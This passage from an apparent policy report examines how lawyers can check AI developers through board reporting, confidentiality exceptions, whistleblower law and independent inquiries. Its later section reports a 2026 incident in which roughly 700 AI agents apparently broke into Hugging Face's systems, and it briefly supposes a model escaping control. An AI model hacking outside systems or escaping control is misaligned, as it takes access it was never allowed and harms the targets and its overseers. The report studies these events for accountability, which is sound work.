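| OpenAI's company board | Can stop it | Yes | Not publicly known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can stop it | Perhaps only with permission, or through the board | Not publicly known |
| Anthropic's board | Can overrule the executives | Yes | Can hire them |
| Anthropic's audit committee | Can investigate and advise the board | Yes, under Part 205 | Legal right to hire them |
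| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can replace some directors | No | Not publicly known |

Both companies could solve much of this in the letters they sign when they hire a law firm. OpenAI could authorise the firm to contact Kolter directly about any safety matter, without asking an executive first. Anthropic could authorise the same contact with a director whom the trust elected. The letters could also set a lower threshold than the law does, allowing the firm to report a serious and credible danger even when it can't identify a law that the company is breaking.

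## Resigning or telling outsiders

When a developer's directors go ahead with a launch despite a legal warning, the company's law firm can stop working on the launch, resign altogether or tell someone outside the company. American conduct rules require a firm to stop helping with a crime or fraud, and sometimes to resign. They seldom require it to tell outsiders, and California mostly forbids doing so.

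### Refusing to help

Model Rule 1.2(d), which Reed Smith's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024) reprints, forbids lawyers from recommending or assisting conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. "Knows" means actual knowledge, but a disciplinary panel can infer it from the circumstances, so a partner who avoided opening the test results can't count on ignorance as a defence. Fraud requires a purpose to deceive, so a developer that carelessly overstates its safety testing isn't committing fraud under the rule.

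Rule 1.2(d) doesn't cover some violations of AI safety law. A company that violates SB 53 by skipping a virus test faces a civil penalty, not a criminal charge, so the rule wouldn't stop a lawyer from helping with the launch as long as the company deceived nobody. But California's version of the rule covers violations of any law. A comment in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* adds that lawyers don't become parties to a crime merely because a client used their advice to commit it.

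Rule 1.16 deals with resignation. In August 2023 the ABA's delegates voted 216 to 102 to amend it, mainly because some lawyers had unwittingly helped clients launder money, JD Supra reports. Lawyers must now "inquire into and assess" the facts of each representation, before they take the work and while they do it. They must refuse or withdraw if the client seeks to use their services for a crime or fraud. The ABA preferred "inquire" to "investigate", the Colorado Judicial Branch notes, but the difference may be small. Hoeflich (2024), in *ABA Formal Opinion 513*, reads the ABA's later guidance as requiring substantial investigation in some cases.

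The amendment binds lawyers only in states that adopt it, and Minnesota had not by July 2025, according to Wernz (2025, *Quandaries & Quagmires*). Where it applies, a firm advising on a launch would probably have to ask for the latest test results if it had reason to suspect that the company's public statements were false. But the firm wouldn't have to resign over a reckless launch if the launch was lawful and the company was honest about it.

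An outside law firm could choose to resign. The Model Rules let a lawyer leave a client who insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, or when leaving won't materially harm the client's interests. California's rules include neither ground, though a lawyer there can leave if the client agrees. Lawyers may also leave, after a warning, if the client fails to meet an obligation regarding their services. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 523* (2026) discusses engagement letters that give lawyers this right. A firm could probably use such a letter to require the developer to hand over the results of every dangerous-capability test before a launch, and resign if it didn't receive them.

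### What a quiet resignation achieves

Lawyers who resign still owe the old client confidentiality, so the client's next firm may learn nothing from them. In June 1980 the head of OPM, a New York computer leasing company, admitted past wrongdoing to its law firm, Singer Hutner, and promised it had stopped. OPM supplied more than half the firm's income. Singer Hutner consulted ethics experts and kept closing loans for OPM, about $60 million of which turned out to be fraudulent. It resigned that September without telling OPM's new lawyers about the fraud, and OPM borrowed about $15 million more on fake leases.

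Outsiders can't learn much from a quiet resignation. Suppose one developer in 50 is hiding a serious violation, and its law firm resigns half the time. Suppose also that 10% of the other developers lose a firm over fees, conflicts of interest or personalities. Only about 9% of resignations would then involve a hidden violation. If firms issued a public notice whenever they left a developer hiding a violation, but did so at only 0.5% of the others, about two-thirds of the notices would involve a hidden violation.

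### Reasonably certain death

A lawyer can normally reveal more than the fact of leaving only under an exception to the duty of confidentiality. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* allows disclosure "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". It also allows disclosure to prevent a crime or fraud that a client is using the lawyer's services to commit, if it is reasonably certain to do substantial financial harm.

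Until 2002, the first exception covered only crimes by the client that were likely to cause imminent death or serious injury. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer whose client has spilled plutonium and will do nothing about it. The plutonium might take years to reach anyone, so the old rule barred the lawyer from disclosing the spill. The ABA dropped the requirements that the harm be imminent and that it result from a crime. Waste360 (2001) predicted that this change would allow lawyers to warn people about defective products.

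The words that remain still set several conditions:

- "May" leaves the choice to the lawyer, who breaks no rule by staying silent.
- "To prevent" excludes past deaths, unless more are coming.
- "Reasonably certain" includes harm that is imminent. According to an ABA comment, it also includes a "present and substantial threat" of later harm. The comment's example, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, is a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer doesn't need to know who will drink it.
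- "Substantial bodily harm" excludes financial loss and invasions of privacy, however serious.
- "Reasonably believes necessary" means that the lawyer actually believes it and that a prudent, competent lawyer could. The lawyer may reveal only what is needed to prevent the harm.

The clearest AI case would be a chatbot that has encouraged several users to kill themselves. Suppose the transcripts show the same failure each time and the engineers have a fix, but executives are delaying it because it would reduce use of the product. The law firm defending the company can reasonably expect more deaths, and it doesn't need to know who will die. It could tell a regulator about the failure and the fix, but not about its plans for the lawsuits. If the families have already published the transcripts, the firm may need to reveal only that a fix exists.

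Without such transcripts, the evidence could be much weaker. If 10 million people use the chatbot, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide each year even without it, assuming roughly the American rate of 14 per 100,000. A chatbot that raised the rate by 1% would cause 14 more deaths a year, but the yearly total typically varies by about 37 through chance alone, so the increase couldn't be detected from the total. The lawyer would need a careful comparison of users who got different versions of the chatbot, which only the company could make.

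The second case is a model with a known dangerous capability. In the earlier example, 14 of 40 beginners completed a key step in making a virus with the model's help, compared with 4 of 40 without it. Suppose users can also easily get round its safeguards. People will die only if someone wants to make the virus, manages the other steps and releases it. If the chance of that is 1 in 200 a year and it would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. That is more than in the chatbot example, but there is a 99.5% chance that nobody dies in a given year.

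A lawyer who wanted to disclose could argue that a threat of 10,000 deaths is "substantial" even if it is unlikely. The client would reply that 1 in 200 is not "reasonably certain" in ordinary English, and that the text of the Model Rules is authoritative while the comments only guide interpretation. The client seems to have the better argument. The lawyer's case would be much stronger if the company's logs showed a particular user already following the model's instructions.

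A disclosure also has to reach someone who can prevent the harm. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe. But California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

A contested estimate of catastrophic risk is even harder to fit into the rule. Suppose some of a developer's researchers privately see a 10% chance that its next model will escape control and kill thousands, while others see a 0.1% chance. Even 10% is far from reasonably certain, and a lawyer has no special ability to decide which group is right. The closest precedent is an argument about climate change. In *Disclosing the Danger*, Flatt (2020) proposes that the exception could permit, and in some states require, lawyers to disclose clients' greenhouse gas emissions, even though the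 harm is delayed and nobody can identify the victims in advance.

Flatt points out that lawyers have considered the exception applicable to hazardous waste since the 1990s, but no state supreme court had applied it to emissions when he wrote. The analogy also fails on the most important point, because climate scientists largely agree that emissions will kill people and argue about how many, while the developer's researchers disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen at all.

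### California's crime requirement

Lawyers in California have less freedom to tell outsiders. A state statute, which the California Legislature's *AB 1987* reproduces, requires them to "maintain inviolate" a client's confidences, "at every peril" to themselves. The Daily Journal's *When Confidentiality Meets Crime* describes the only stated exception in the conduct rule, which lets lawyers disclose what they reasonably think is needed to stop a crime that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

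"Likely" is easier to satisfy than "reasonably certain", but the crime requirement excludes most dangerous AI releases. A violation of SB 53 is not a crime. In an extreme case, delaying the chatbot fix might be criminal negligence, but a lawyer who disclosed on that basis would risk professional discipline if the State Bar disagreed.

The text, as printed in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), doesn't require the client to be the person committing the crime. If a developer's logs show a user planning a poisoning and the executives refuse to call the police, the law firm could probably disclose the plan. Future misuse by an unknown person would be much harder to describe as a likely criminal act.

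Before disclosing, the lawyer must, if reasonable in the circumstances, both try to persuade the client to prevent the harm and tell the client that disclosure is possible. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules* (2026) also confirms that a lawyer who stays silent does not violate the rule.

Some states, however, require lawyers to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) imposes this duty. Illinois does too, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, which describes a lawyer who asked whether he had to tell the court about a client who could not stop using heroin.

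| | Model Rule | California | Illinois and North Dakota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot that will go on causing deaths without a fix | May disclose | Only if the delay is a crime | Must disclose |
| Dangerous capability with weak safeguards | Doubtful | Only to prevent a likely crime, such as a known user's plan | Doubtful, but compulsory if the exception applies |
| Contested estimate of catastrophe | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

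A compulsory rule makes it easier for a lawyer to stand up to a client, because the lawyer can honestly claim to have no choice. But it covers no more cases than the Model Rule, and a nervous lawyer can avoid it by deciding that the deaths are not quite reasonably certain.

Many of the firms that advise California's developers have their main offices elsewhere. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer doing work outside court normally follows the rules of the place where the conduct occurred or, if its main effect is elsewhere, the rules of that place. A New York partner advising a San Francisco developer might therefore have an arguable right to disclose something that the developer's own lawyers must keep secret, though few partners would want to be the first to test it.

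### Disclosure for the company's sake

Model Rule 1.13(c) lets a lawyer who has already gone to the board tell outsiders about a clear violation of law, even when Rule 1.6 would not allow it. The directors must have insisted on the violation or failed to deal with it, and the lawyer must reasonably believe that it is reasonably certain to injure the organisation substantially. The ABA limits disclosure to what is necessary to protect the organisation.

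As with reporting up, harm to the public counts only to the extent that it harms the company, so this exception is little use against a dangerous launch that would make money even after fines and lawsuits. It also excludes lawyers who are defending the company, so the firm in the chatbot case would have to rely on the exception for deaths.

Some states have also narrowed this permission. The North Carolina State Bar allows disclosure only as far as Rule 1.6 does. California's version gives no extra permission, so a lawyer whose warning the board has rejected can usually only resign.

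### The noisy withdrawal proposal

After Enron, the SEC tried to make some resignations public. In November 2002 the SEC proposed a duty of noisy withdrawal, meaning that a lawyer would resign in a way that told outsiders something was wrong. It would have applied when outside lawyers had reported a material violation up to the board, received no appropriate response, and believed that the violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to do substantial financial harm. They would have had to do three things:

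1. Resign, citing "professional considerations".
2. Notify the SEC within one business day.
3. Disown any document they had helped to prepare for the SEC that they believed was or might be materially false.

Staff lawyers would have had to disown the documents but not resign.

Bar groups objected that clients would stop confiding in lawyers who might have to signal their suspicions to a regulator, and that the plan conflicted with state confidentiality rules. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Plan Takes Disclosure Too Far* argued that the plan went beyond the reporting up Congress had asked for. In January 2003 the SEC (2003) adopted the reporting-up rules but held back noisy withdrawal and proposed an alternative in which the lawyer would resign and notify only the company. The company would then have two business days to report the resignation to the SEC.

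Supporters thought the objections were exaggerated. Public Citizen (2003), a consumer group, argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the SEC the necessary authority, and that the ABA's own rules and those of most states already treated noisy withdrawal as compatible with confidentiality. This fairly answers the claim that the proposal would overturn the profession's basic values, but those rules let lawyers choose whether to signal trouble, and the proposal would have removed that choice.

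Two law professors made broader arguments for requiring lawyers to act. Susan Koniak argued that lawyers who keep quiet while a client uses their work to deceive investors may be assisting the fraud, so a duty to disown the work added little to existing law. William Simon doubted that strict secrecy makes business clients much more candid, because the existing exceptions to it were too complicated for most clients to predict.

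The bar's strongest practical objection was that a mistaken lawyer could make a company's share price collapse. The alternative version reduced this danger by letting the company explain itself, but it relied on a company that had just ignored its lawyer to report honestly. The SEC has never adopted either version. In August 2003 the ABA loosened its own rules by adding the exceptions for financial fraud and for violations that the board won't address, which weakened the case for federal action.

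Noisy withdrawal would help only a little with AI releases, because a firm that gave its advice orally has no document to disown. If the firm instead stated in a letter that a developer follows its safety framework, it can withdraw the letter, and people who relied on it will notice.

### What a lawyer may tell the SEC

Part 205 does let the lawyers it covers reveal confidential information to the SEC without the client's consent. They may do so as far as reasonably necessary to:

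- prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors;
- stop the company from lying to the SEC in an investigation or other proceeding;
- repair the financial damage from a material violation in which the company used the lawyer's services.

In the earlier example, where tests contradict the risk report, suppose the audit committee insists on repeating the false claim in the annual report. The partner could tell the SEC about the tests if she thought investors would lose substantial sums. She couldn't use this permission to warn a public health agency, or to tell the SEC about a model whose dangers the company had described truthfully.

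Part 205's permission to disclose information to the SEC conflicts with stricter state rules. In 2003 the Washington State Bar Association warned its members against disclosures to the SEC that state rules forbade. The SEC's general counsel replied that Part 205 overrides those rules. Under Part 205, lawyers who comply with it in good faith can't be disciplined under inconsistent state standards, but it is unclear whether using an optional permission counts as complying. The risk is greatest in California, where the duty of confidentiality is set by a statute with no exception for financial fraud. Courts do not seem to have settled the question, so cautious lawyers there will probably stay silent.

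### Whistleblower laws

California's *SB 53* forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Outside lawyers are not the developer's employees, so the act does not protect them.

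California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report violations of law, but again not contractors. According to the text on FindLaw, it also excludes employees who breach lawyer-client privilege. New York's law is broader, since it covers contractors and reports of dangers that aren't illegal.

A developer's own lawyer might qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections if the job includes managing incident risks. The whistleblower provisions do not exclude privileged material, but the act leaves duties under other laws in place, so the duty of confidentiality presumably still applies. The lawyer would be safer using the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. The company must share reports from that channel with its officers and directors at least quarterly, though that could be too late to affect a launch.

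SB 53 may help more by protecting an engineer who knows the same facts. The engineer can report a dangerous test result to the attorney general even when the lawyer can't, and the developer may not use a contract to prevent it. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Lawyers often draft contracts that restrict what employees can say, but a California lawyer asked to write one that violates SB 53 would now have to refuse.

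Congress has considered wider protection. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would cover independent contractors and would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even if the danger breaks no law. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. An outside lawyer might count as an independent contractor, but the 2025 bill would protect only a "lawful act", and a disclosure that violates the duty of confidentiality may not be one. Neither proposal had become law by August 2026.

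The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers who report securities fraud already extends to law firms. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the US Supreme Court held that it covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. An associate fired for reporting a client's fraud may therefore be able to sue the firm. A partner who co-owns the firm may not count as an employee.

### Wadler v. Bio-Rad

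Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad, a California company that sells medical products. In 2009 an internal audit found that the company's salespeople had made improper payments in Vietnam and Thailand, and Wadler recommended hiring outside counsel, according to Ropes & Gray's *Catnip for Whistleblowers* (2019). He later suspected bribery in China as well and sent the audit committee a memo about it, according to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Most of Jury Verdict*. Bio-Rad fired him in 2013, a few months after the memo, and said he was bad at his job.

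Wadler sued, and before the trial the company tried to keep its privileged communications out of evidence. The judge let him use them, holding that the Sarbanes-Oxley protections override privilege, according to Hauberg's *Whistleblower Litigation and the Bio-Rad Case*. In February 2017 the jury took three hours to award him nearly $11 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Jury Awards Ousted General Counsel Nearly $11 Million in Whistleblower Retaliation Action* (2017). The evidence included a critical performance review dated before his dismissal, but computer records showed that the chief executive had created it afterwards.

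In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019), the Ninth Circuit cut almost $3 million from the award but upheld the part that rested on California law. The money it cut had been awarded under the Dodd-Frank Act, which doubles back pay for whistleblowers. The Supreme Court had held in 2018 that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, and Wadler had instead reported internally, as Part 205 requires lawyers to do first.

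The case is encouraging for a general counsel who objects, but much less so for an outside firm. Wadler was an employee claiming he had been fired unfairly, whereas a client can drop its outside lawyers at almost any time without giving a reason. He also revealed the company's secrets in court to prove it had retaliated against him, not to prevent the bribery.

Lawyers who reveal too much can also defeat their own cause. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a fraud suit against Quest Diagnostics and one of its subsidiaries because the subsidiary's former general counsel, who had helped to bring the case, had disclosed more than was necessary to prevent the alleged crime. The Model Rules let lawyers consult another lawyer in confidence about their own duties, which would be a sensible step before calling a regulator about a client's AI model.

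## Hiring a law firm to investigate

After something goes wrong, directors can hire a law firm to find out what happened. The firm normally reports only to its client, so the public learns what the directors choose to release. The best-known such inquiry at an AI developer followed OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023.

### How a board sets up an inquiry

The board usually starts by forming a special committee of directors who have no stake in the outcome. The committee chooses a law firm and signs an engagement letter that sets out what the firm will investigate. The company then orders staff to keep their emails and messages. The lawyers generally read the documents before they interview anyone, so they can ask witnesses about them. Finally, they tell the committee what they found, and the committee recommends a course of action to the board.

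Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards like to use law firms because privilege protects the findings. He said these inquiries generally look for failures to follow the law and head off complaints that the board did nothing. He also thought publishing the results was generally against a company's interests. A board that wants to reassure the public therefore has to give up some of the secrecy that made a law firm attractive.

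Witnesses have reasons to be careful too. Lawyers normally begin an interview by warning the witness that they represent the company, and that the company may disclose what the witness says. An employee with a complaint about the chief executive therefore has to trust the directors as well as the lawyers. The firm can leave names out of its findings, but the details may still identify people. If only four people attended a meeting, describing it narrows the source to those four. The committee can reduce the problem by agreeing in the engagement letter not to ask who said what.

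### The WilmerHale review

Altman accepted an inquiry as part of the deal that ended OpenAI's leadership dispute. He returned as chief executive, initially without a board seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, he said the new board's three directors would oversee "an independent review of recent events". They were Bret Taylor, the chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the only member left from the old board.

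By 8 December, only Taylor and Summers were on the committee in charge. Leaving out D'Angelo made sense, because he had taken part in the dismissal. But the other two weren't entirely neutral either. They had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he was unfit to lead would have undone that deal. Most of the staff had also just threatened to leave if he didn't return.

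Taylor and Summers interviewed several leading law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law that the inquiry "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. He said this before the firm had found anything, so he was guessing at the board's motives.

OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It had briefed the committee several times. OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words, with these main findings:

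- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the dismissal.
- The old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The old board did not act because of worries about safety or security, how fast OpenAI was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The old board acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and gave Altman no chance to answer its concerns.
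- It had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. A company's directors control its legal privilege, so he gained a say in whether the findings would be released, unless he recused himself.

The summary leaves out the most important point, which is whether the old board was right that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. WilmerHale confirmed only that this was the board's real reason for removing him. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal doesn't settle the question, because a board is seldom obliged to dismiss anyone. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) noted that OpenAI had stopped short of explaining where the loss of trust came from.

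Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

A short favourable summary of a law firm's investigation shouldn't change an outsider's mind much. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a chief executive misled the board. If the directors control the wording, a favourable summary might follow in 95% of cases where the executive was honest and 70% where they weren't. The summary should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 33%. If the directors had promised to publish the evidence too, perhaps only 10% of the dishonest cases would end favourably, and a favourable result would lower the estimate to about 7%.

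### What came out later

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that WilmerHale had not written a report and that its lawyers had given their findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Journalists had assumed in March 2024 that there was a written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), for example, said that the lawyers "submitted their report".

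People close to the inquiry complained to the magazine that WilmerHale's investigators had at first failed to contact some important people, and had concentrated on the events around the dismissal instead of Altman's longer record on honesty. Some witnesses worried that the firm wasn't doing enough to keep them anonymous. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview about the article, Farrow said that some people inside OpenAI felt that things had been "deliberately not documented".

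Some of the lawyers defended the review as independent and careful. Taylor also stood by it and said the oral briefings made a formal written report unnecessary. The published description of the scope partly supports them, since it includes management problems that people had raised with the old board and other issues the firm found itself. The critics were mostly anonymous, and some may have wanted Altman gone. WilmerHale also can't answer them in detail without OpenAI's permission.

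Elon Musk had sued OpenAI a week before the review ended, and his lawyers would certainly have tried to get a written report, so there was an understandable legal reason not to produce one. But without a written report, the dispute is very hard to settle. People disagree even about who heard the findings. Altman told the magazine he believed that the directors who joined later had all received the briefing, but another person with knowledge of the matter denied it.

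The finding about safety also looks weaker in hindsight. In May 2024 Toner said in a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Taylor replied by citing WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal wasn't about product safety. Both could be right, because directors who think an executive has misdescribed a safety review may dismiss him for dishonesty without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But most people who read the summary would conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. If Toner's account is accurate, Taylor's reply is an example of legal cover, because it used a finding about the directors' motives to answer a complaint about safety.

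In May 2026, Mira Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that lawyers had excused a model from safety review. Her testimony makes the gap look more serious. WilmerHale's public summary doesn't mention the exchange, so readers can't tell whether the firm examined it and thought it unimportant or never saw it.

### Uber and General Motors

Other companies have published more about their investigations. In February 2017 the engineer Susan Fowler wrote that her manager at Uber had propositioned her and that the personnel department had protected him. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his colleague Tammy Albarrán from the law firm Covington & Burling to examine its workplace. A second firm, Perkins Coie, investigated individual complaints. By early June it had reviewed 215 complaints, and Uber had dismissed more than 20 people.

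Covington's inquiry had an obvious weakness, because Holder had already worked for Uber on another matter. Two early investors, Mitch and Freada Kapor, complained publicly that Uber had chosen insiders to investigate it. Even so, the board accepted all of Covington's recommendations and published them. The first was to review Travis Kalanick's responsibilities as chief executive and give some of them to other people. He resigned a week later under pressure from investors. Uber kept the underlying findings secret, so outsiders couldn't see what Covington believed had happened.

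General Motors (GM) went much further in 2014, when it published most of Anton Valukas's report on its delayed ignition switch recall. The report gives names, dates and quotations from emails, so readers have evidence they can use to challenge its conclusions. Critics who doubted that senior executives were blameless could cite the report itself. Much of what outsiders know about the warnings GM's outside lawyers had given also comes from the report.

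| | OpenAI | Uber | GM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigating firm | WilmerHale | Covington & Burling | Jenner & Block |
| Announced | March 2024 | June 2017 | June 2014 |
| People interviewed | Dozens | More than 200 | More than 230 |
| Documents | More than 30,000 | More than 3 million | More than 41 million collected |
| What the public received | A summary of about 400 words | 13 pages of recommendations | A report of more than 300 pages, with redactions |

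The numbers of interviews and documents are weak evidence of each investigation's quality, since GM is a far larger company and its inquiry covered more than a decade. GM also faced pressure from Congress, prosecutors and bereaved families, whereas the people with most influence over OpenAI, its staff and investors, mainly wanted Altman back. A board will probably publish more when someone powerful demands it.

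GM's experience also weakens the argument that a company has to keep everything secret to protect its privilege. People suing GM demanded the lawyers' interview notes, arguing that GM had given up legal protection for the notes by releasing the report. In 2015 a federal judge in New York disagreed and let GM withhold them, though other courts may be less willing to do so.

### The hacking incidents of 2026

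No law firm appears to have published an inquiry into any of the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI promised a public technical report and a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The outside organisations named in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* are the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The report refers to advisers "including" CrowdStrike, so a law firm may have worked on the incident without the public knowing.

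METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they worked through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of models' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 700 AI agents (models working on tasks by themselves) had joined the attack. A law firm couldn't have done this without hiring similar experts.

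However, OpenAI set the scope by asking seven questions, mostly about a single week in July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. A law firm might have been more useful on some of those subjects, such as who at OpenAI knew about the earlier incidents and what they told the directors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report covers the longer period, while the outsiders' 91 pages concentrate on the agents. The public therefore had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its people did.

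The researchers took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with developers such as OpenAI and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though METR stood by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

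### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

METR soon got better terms from Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that Anthropic had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, though it decides what falls into each category, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

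Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they agreed to do the review before the new terms, when Anthropic could still have blocked it. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but readers can learn this only about reviews that a company allows to be published.

The new terms had their first serious test on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR responded by listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review contains no such list.

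METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but admitted in the private version, which METR read, that the true figure might be above two.

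METR could make this difference public, whereas a law firm that noticed it could ordinarily have raised it only with Anthropic.

If an outside evaluator gives a verdict without showing the evidence, the public still has to take it on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for that to be enough. Researchers haven't agreed how to measure the risk, so evaluators can't simply verify a company's safety claims, and other researchers need to see the evidence too. Cotra was one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

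A company that dislikes where an assessment is going may also be able to withdraw. A reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* points to a footnote saying that companies in that pilot could leave silently at any time. METR negotiated its agreements for the pilot with help from its own law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). Outside lawyers are useful here because a nonprofit with little experience of such contracts could easily sign away its right to publish.

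METR's arrangement isn't a complete substitute for a law firm's inquiry. METR's researchers are experts in what models can do, whereas lawyers are better at establishing who knew about a danger, whether they told the board and whether they broke the law. After a serious incident, a board would probably need both kinds of investigation. The technical investigators should have their own contract with the board, so that the law firm's privilege doesn't cover their findings.

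### Terms to ask for

It is easiest to agree on fair terms at the beginning, before anyone knows who will look bad. A board or a regulator should ask for these:

- The directors in charge had no part in the disputed decision and didn't join the board through a deal that the findings could upset. If there are no such directors, the company appoints one.
- The firm has never advised on the matter and agrees not to take other work from the company for a couple of years. Otherwise it could repeat Vinson & Elkins's position at Enron.
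- The directors publish the questions at the start, and the firm can add to them. In a case like OpenAI's, one question should be whether what the executive told the board was true.
- The company lets current and former staff speak freely to the investigators and agrees not to ask for their names. The firm reports how many people refused to talk, and whether it failed to reach anyone important.
- Technical investigators can run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR asks for all of these, and for ways to search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
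- The firm writes down its findings of fact, separately from its legal advice. Every director receives them, including any who join later.
- The company publishes the findings by an agreed date. It can remove only listed kinds of information, such as security details and personal data, and the investigators can say whether the removals matter.
- If anyone ends the inquiry early, the company has to announce it.

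Publication will make some witnesses say less, because they expect to read about themselves later. The promise not to ask for names helps, and the firm can give the directors a confidential annex for details that would identify someone. But the annex should contain only those details, or the embarrassing findings will end up there too.

A regulator could insist on approving the investigators and receiving the full report, conditions that a board may not want to impose on itself. When GM settled its criminal case over the ignition switch in 2015, it had to accept an independent monitor to review how it handled safety problems. A state attorney general who settles with an AI developer could ask for a similar monitor who reports to the state and is free to hire people who can test the models.

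## What studies show about lawyers' restraining effect

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that got into serious trouble, such as Enron, Lehman and General Motors. Statistical studies also cover ordinary companies, so they can better show what lawyers usually do. There seems to be no published study or survey of law firms that advise AI developers. The closest research covers listed companies and mostly concerns in-house lawyers.

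### Outside lawyers

SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If something looks unclear or incomplete, they write to the company, which can explain itself, amend the filing or argue. In *Securities Law Expertise and Corporate Disclosure*, Bozanic, Choudhary and Merkley (2019) used this correspondence to study whether securities lawyers help the regulator get better information or help the company resist.

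Researchers found that lawyers sometimes resisted disclosure and sometimes acted as gatekeepers. When lawyers helped answer the SEC's questions, companies redacted more from their filings and amended fewer of their earlier disclosures. But their next annual reports were easier to read and had more cautionary language, and they later had fewer restatements (corrections of published accounts) and fewer letters from the SEC. The lawyers resisted most when disclosure would have revealed commercially valuable information or when the SEC's question might lead to an amendment. They behaved more like gatekeepers when the question was complex.

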